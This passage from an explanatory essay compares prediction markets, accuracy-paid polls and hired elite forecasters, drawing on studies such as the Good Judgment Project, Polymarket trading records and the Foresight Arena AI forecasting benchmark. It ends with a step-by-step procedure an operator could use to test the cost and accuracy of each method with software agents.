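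*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared a market scoring rule with a poll that paid for accuracy. Groups of three students saw a few flips of a coin that landed heads either 20% or 40% of the time, then forecast another flip. A harder version used three coins and had eight possible outcomes. In the poll, each student reported probabilities five times, seeing the group's average before each new report. A logarithmic rule then paid everyone according to the final average.

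The table shows the average distance between each group's forecast and the one that its combined evidence justified, so lower is better.

| Method | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With eight outcomes, the poll and the market scoring rule both clearly beat the double auction, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. With two outcomes, the market scoring rule had the largest average error, though none of its differences from the other methods was significant at the 5% level.

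Healy and colleagues attribute part of the poll's success to averaging. In the two-outcome task, the last report in the poll was worse than average in 28 of 32 rounds, but the poll's final forecast was worse than average in only 8. Under a market scoring rule, the last report is the forecast, and it was worse than average in 18 rounds. In the software market, a single confused trader can likewise spoil the forecast if nobody corrects the price before the operator reads it.

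The students in the poll also had little reason to mislead each other, since they all earned the same amount. Shared pay would work less well for forty agents belonging to strangers, because an agent could do no research and still be paid. To reward one agent with $1 for its examination, the operator would have to pay all forty agents $1 each.

### Forecasting tournaments

The largest comparisons come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. In the first, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), more than 2,400 people forecast 261 political events. The researchers randomly assigned them to trade in a double-auction market or state probabilities in polls, either alone or in teams.

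The market was more accurate than a simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for under- or overconfidence. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the reduction in error was 10% to 20%.

Part of the market's deficit in accuracy came from its use of a double auction. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to an LMSR market or a double auction and compared the prices on 147 questions. The average Brier score was 0.211 for the LMSR and 0.245 for the double auction, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 2 is the worst possible. The LMSR's advantage was largest on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

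They then compared LMSR markets with weighted team polls on 136 new questions. Each method had one ordinary crowd and one elite crowd of people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season.

| Crowd | LMSR market | Weighted team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 404 traders, 430 poll members | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite: 122 traders, 139 poll members | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The choice of method made no statistically significant difference. The polls' overall advantage was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010. Choosing better forecasters improved the score by 0.045, although the elite crowds were less than a third of the size. Logarithmic scores showed a similar pattern.

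The elite market's prices were also too close to 0.50. Atanasov and colleagues adjusted for this by raising the odds to the power of 1.32, which turns a price of 0.80 into 0.86. This improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161 and closed most of the gap with the poll.

The market's settings may explain some of the caution. Shares paid $100 in play money, b was 250 shares, and each trader started with $10,000. A trader who spent all of it on one question could raise the price from 0.50 only to 0.66. Atanasov and colleagues note that a lower b would also make the prices bolder.

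These tournaments had no untrusted agents, since no participant had a known reason to lie. Participants received gift certificates for making enough forecasts, regardless of accuracy, and competed for places on a leaderboard. Team members shared information, so the polls did not consist of forty independent answers. The researchers didn't randomly assign the elite forecasters to markets and polls, so the comparison between the two elite crowds is less reliable than the others.

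An operator might combine the advantages of both methods by also asking traders for their beliefs. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), people in a prediction market had to state a probability before every trade. Their combined statements were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and statements and prices together were more accurate than prices alone. The software market could collect such statements almost for free, but an untrusted agent could lie unless the operator also paid for accuracy.

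### Hiring the informed few

If a few good agents do most of the useful forecasting, the operator could hire them instead of running a market. The tournament supports this idea, since a simple average of the forecasts from two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, was more accurate than the weighted forecasts of 430 ordinary participants.

Polymarket's trading records support the same conclusion. Roberto Gomez-Cram and three other economists studied 1.7 million accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the correct outcome, as Gomez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. Most accounts added volume without improving accuracy, and their losses funded the informed traders' profits. The same share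 of the forty agents in the software market would be about one agent.

The operator must first find that agent. A trader's total profit is not always a reliable guide, because some people win large bets by luck, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. The economists compared each account's results with what it would have earned by choosing the direction of its trades at random. Even then, only 44% of the accounts they classed as skilled still qualified in later data, according to a summary by LeCompte. At that rate, an operator that hired ten such traders could expect four or five to still qualify.

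Polls may reveal skill faster. Among ordinary tournament participants, the correlation between one season's ranking and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can decide a person's rank. Among elite forecasters, however, those who had qualified through markets later did as well in polls as those who had qualified through polls.

Robin Hanson objects that someone has to choose the elite. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, he worries that whoever does would favor insiders, and he recommends keeping public markets open to as many traders as possible. He is more willing to restrict entry when a private owner runs the markets for its own use, which is the software operator's situation. He also points out that skilled speculators now earn most of their profits from less skilled ones, so a market open only to the elite might need a subsidy, which an LMSR operator already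 provides.

The best agent may also change with the question. An agent with a long record on political events might know nothing about this package, while an unknown agent has just found the flaw. An open market lets the unknown agent act on its discovery at once, whereas someone hiring agents would have to find it first.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows how an operator could build track records for AI agents. Agents give probabilities on Polymarket questions, and the system scores these forecasts directly, without trading. Each agent submits its forecasts in a coded form that nobody else can read, then reveals them after the deadline, so agents can't copy each other.

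Five AI models made about 350 forecasts each between January and April 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average squared error of 0.1945, compared with 0.1995 for Polymarket's prices. That lead was too small to rule out luck, and two of the models did worse than the prices. Stronger models have come out since. The models could look up Polymarket's prices before answering, so the result doesn't show how well they would do without a market.

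Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 questions to reliably detect a true advantage of 0.02 over the market, and about 56 to detect an advantage of 0.05. About two out of forty agents with no advantage would also pass the usual 5% test. Atanasov wrote that about twenty questions were enough to improve the weights in a large poll, but weighting many forecasters takes less evidence than relying on one.

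### A test the operator can run

An operator with many questions can measure which method produces more accurate forecasts for the same money. The comparison should include a cheap alternative, because a market may be only slightly more accurate. *Prediction Without Markets* found that the Las Vegas betting market predicted football scores only 3% more accurately than a simple statistical model, and 1% more accurately than a poll of fans.

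1. Use past questions to choose b, the weights for averaging and the best single model. Then fix these choices and hold back a new set of questions for the test.
2. Divide the agents at random between the market and separate payment, keeping accounts with the same owner or similar errors together. An agent that took part in both could use research from one to profit in the other, which would make the market look too cheap. Collect the separate forecasts and the single model's forecast without showing anyone the price.
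3. Record all three forecasts at the moment the operator would make its decision. Limit them to between 0.01 and 0.99, because a forecast of 0 for something that happens has an infinitely bad logarithmic score.
4. For each question, calculate ln(forecast probability of the actual outcome / 0.50), and average the results for each method. Suppose two methods typically forecast 0.80 and 0.70 when the truth is 0.75. Detecting an average difference of 0.10 nats then takes about 34 questions, and detecting 0.03 nats takes about 370.
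5. Add up everything each method cost, including computing, identity checks and the questions used to find good agents, and divide by its improvement. If the market opens at 0.50 and the operator uses its closing price, the trading loss is exactly b dollars per nat. Separate payment has to beat that figure plus the market's other costs.
6. Compare the cost of each further improvement too. A single $1 examination costs only $17.66 per nat but leaves the forecast at 0.67 or 0.33. Moving from seven separate agents to the market with b = $27.40 adds 0.048 nats for $2.43, or about $51 per extra nat. The operator should pay that only if a better decision is worth more.
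7. Repeat the test with a few hostile accounts that the operator controls. Real attackers have little reason to spend money on practice questions, so a method can win the ordinary test and still fail when a $1 million contract depends on the forecast.
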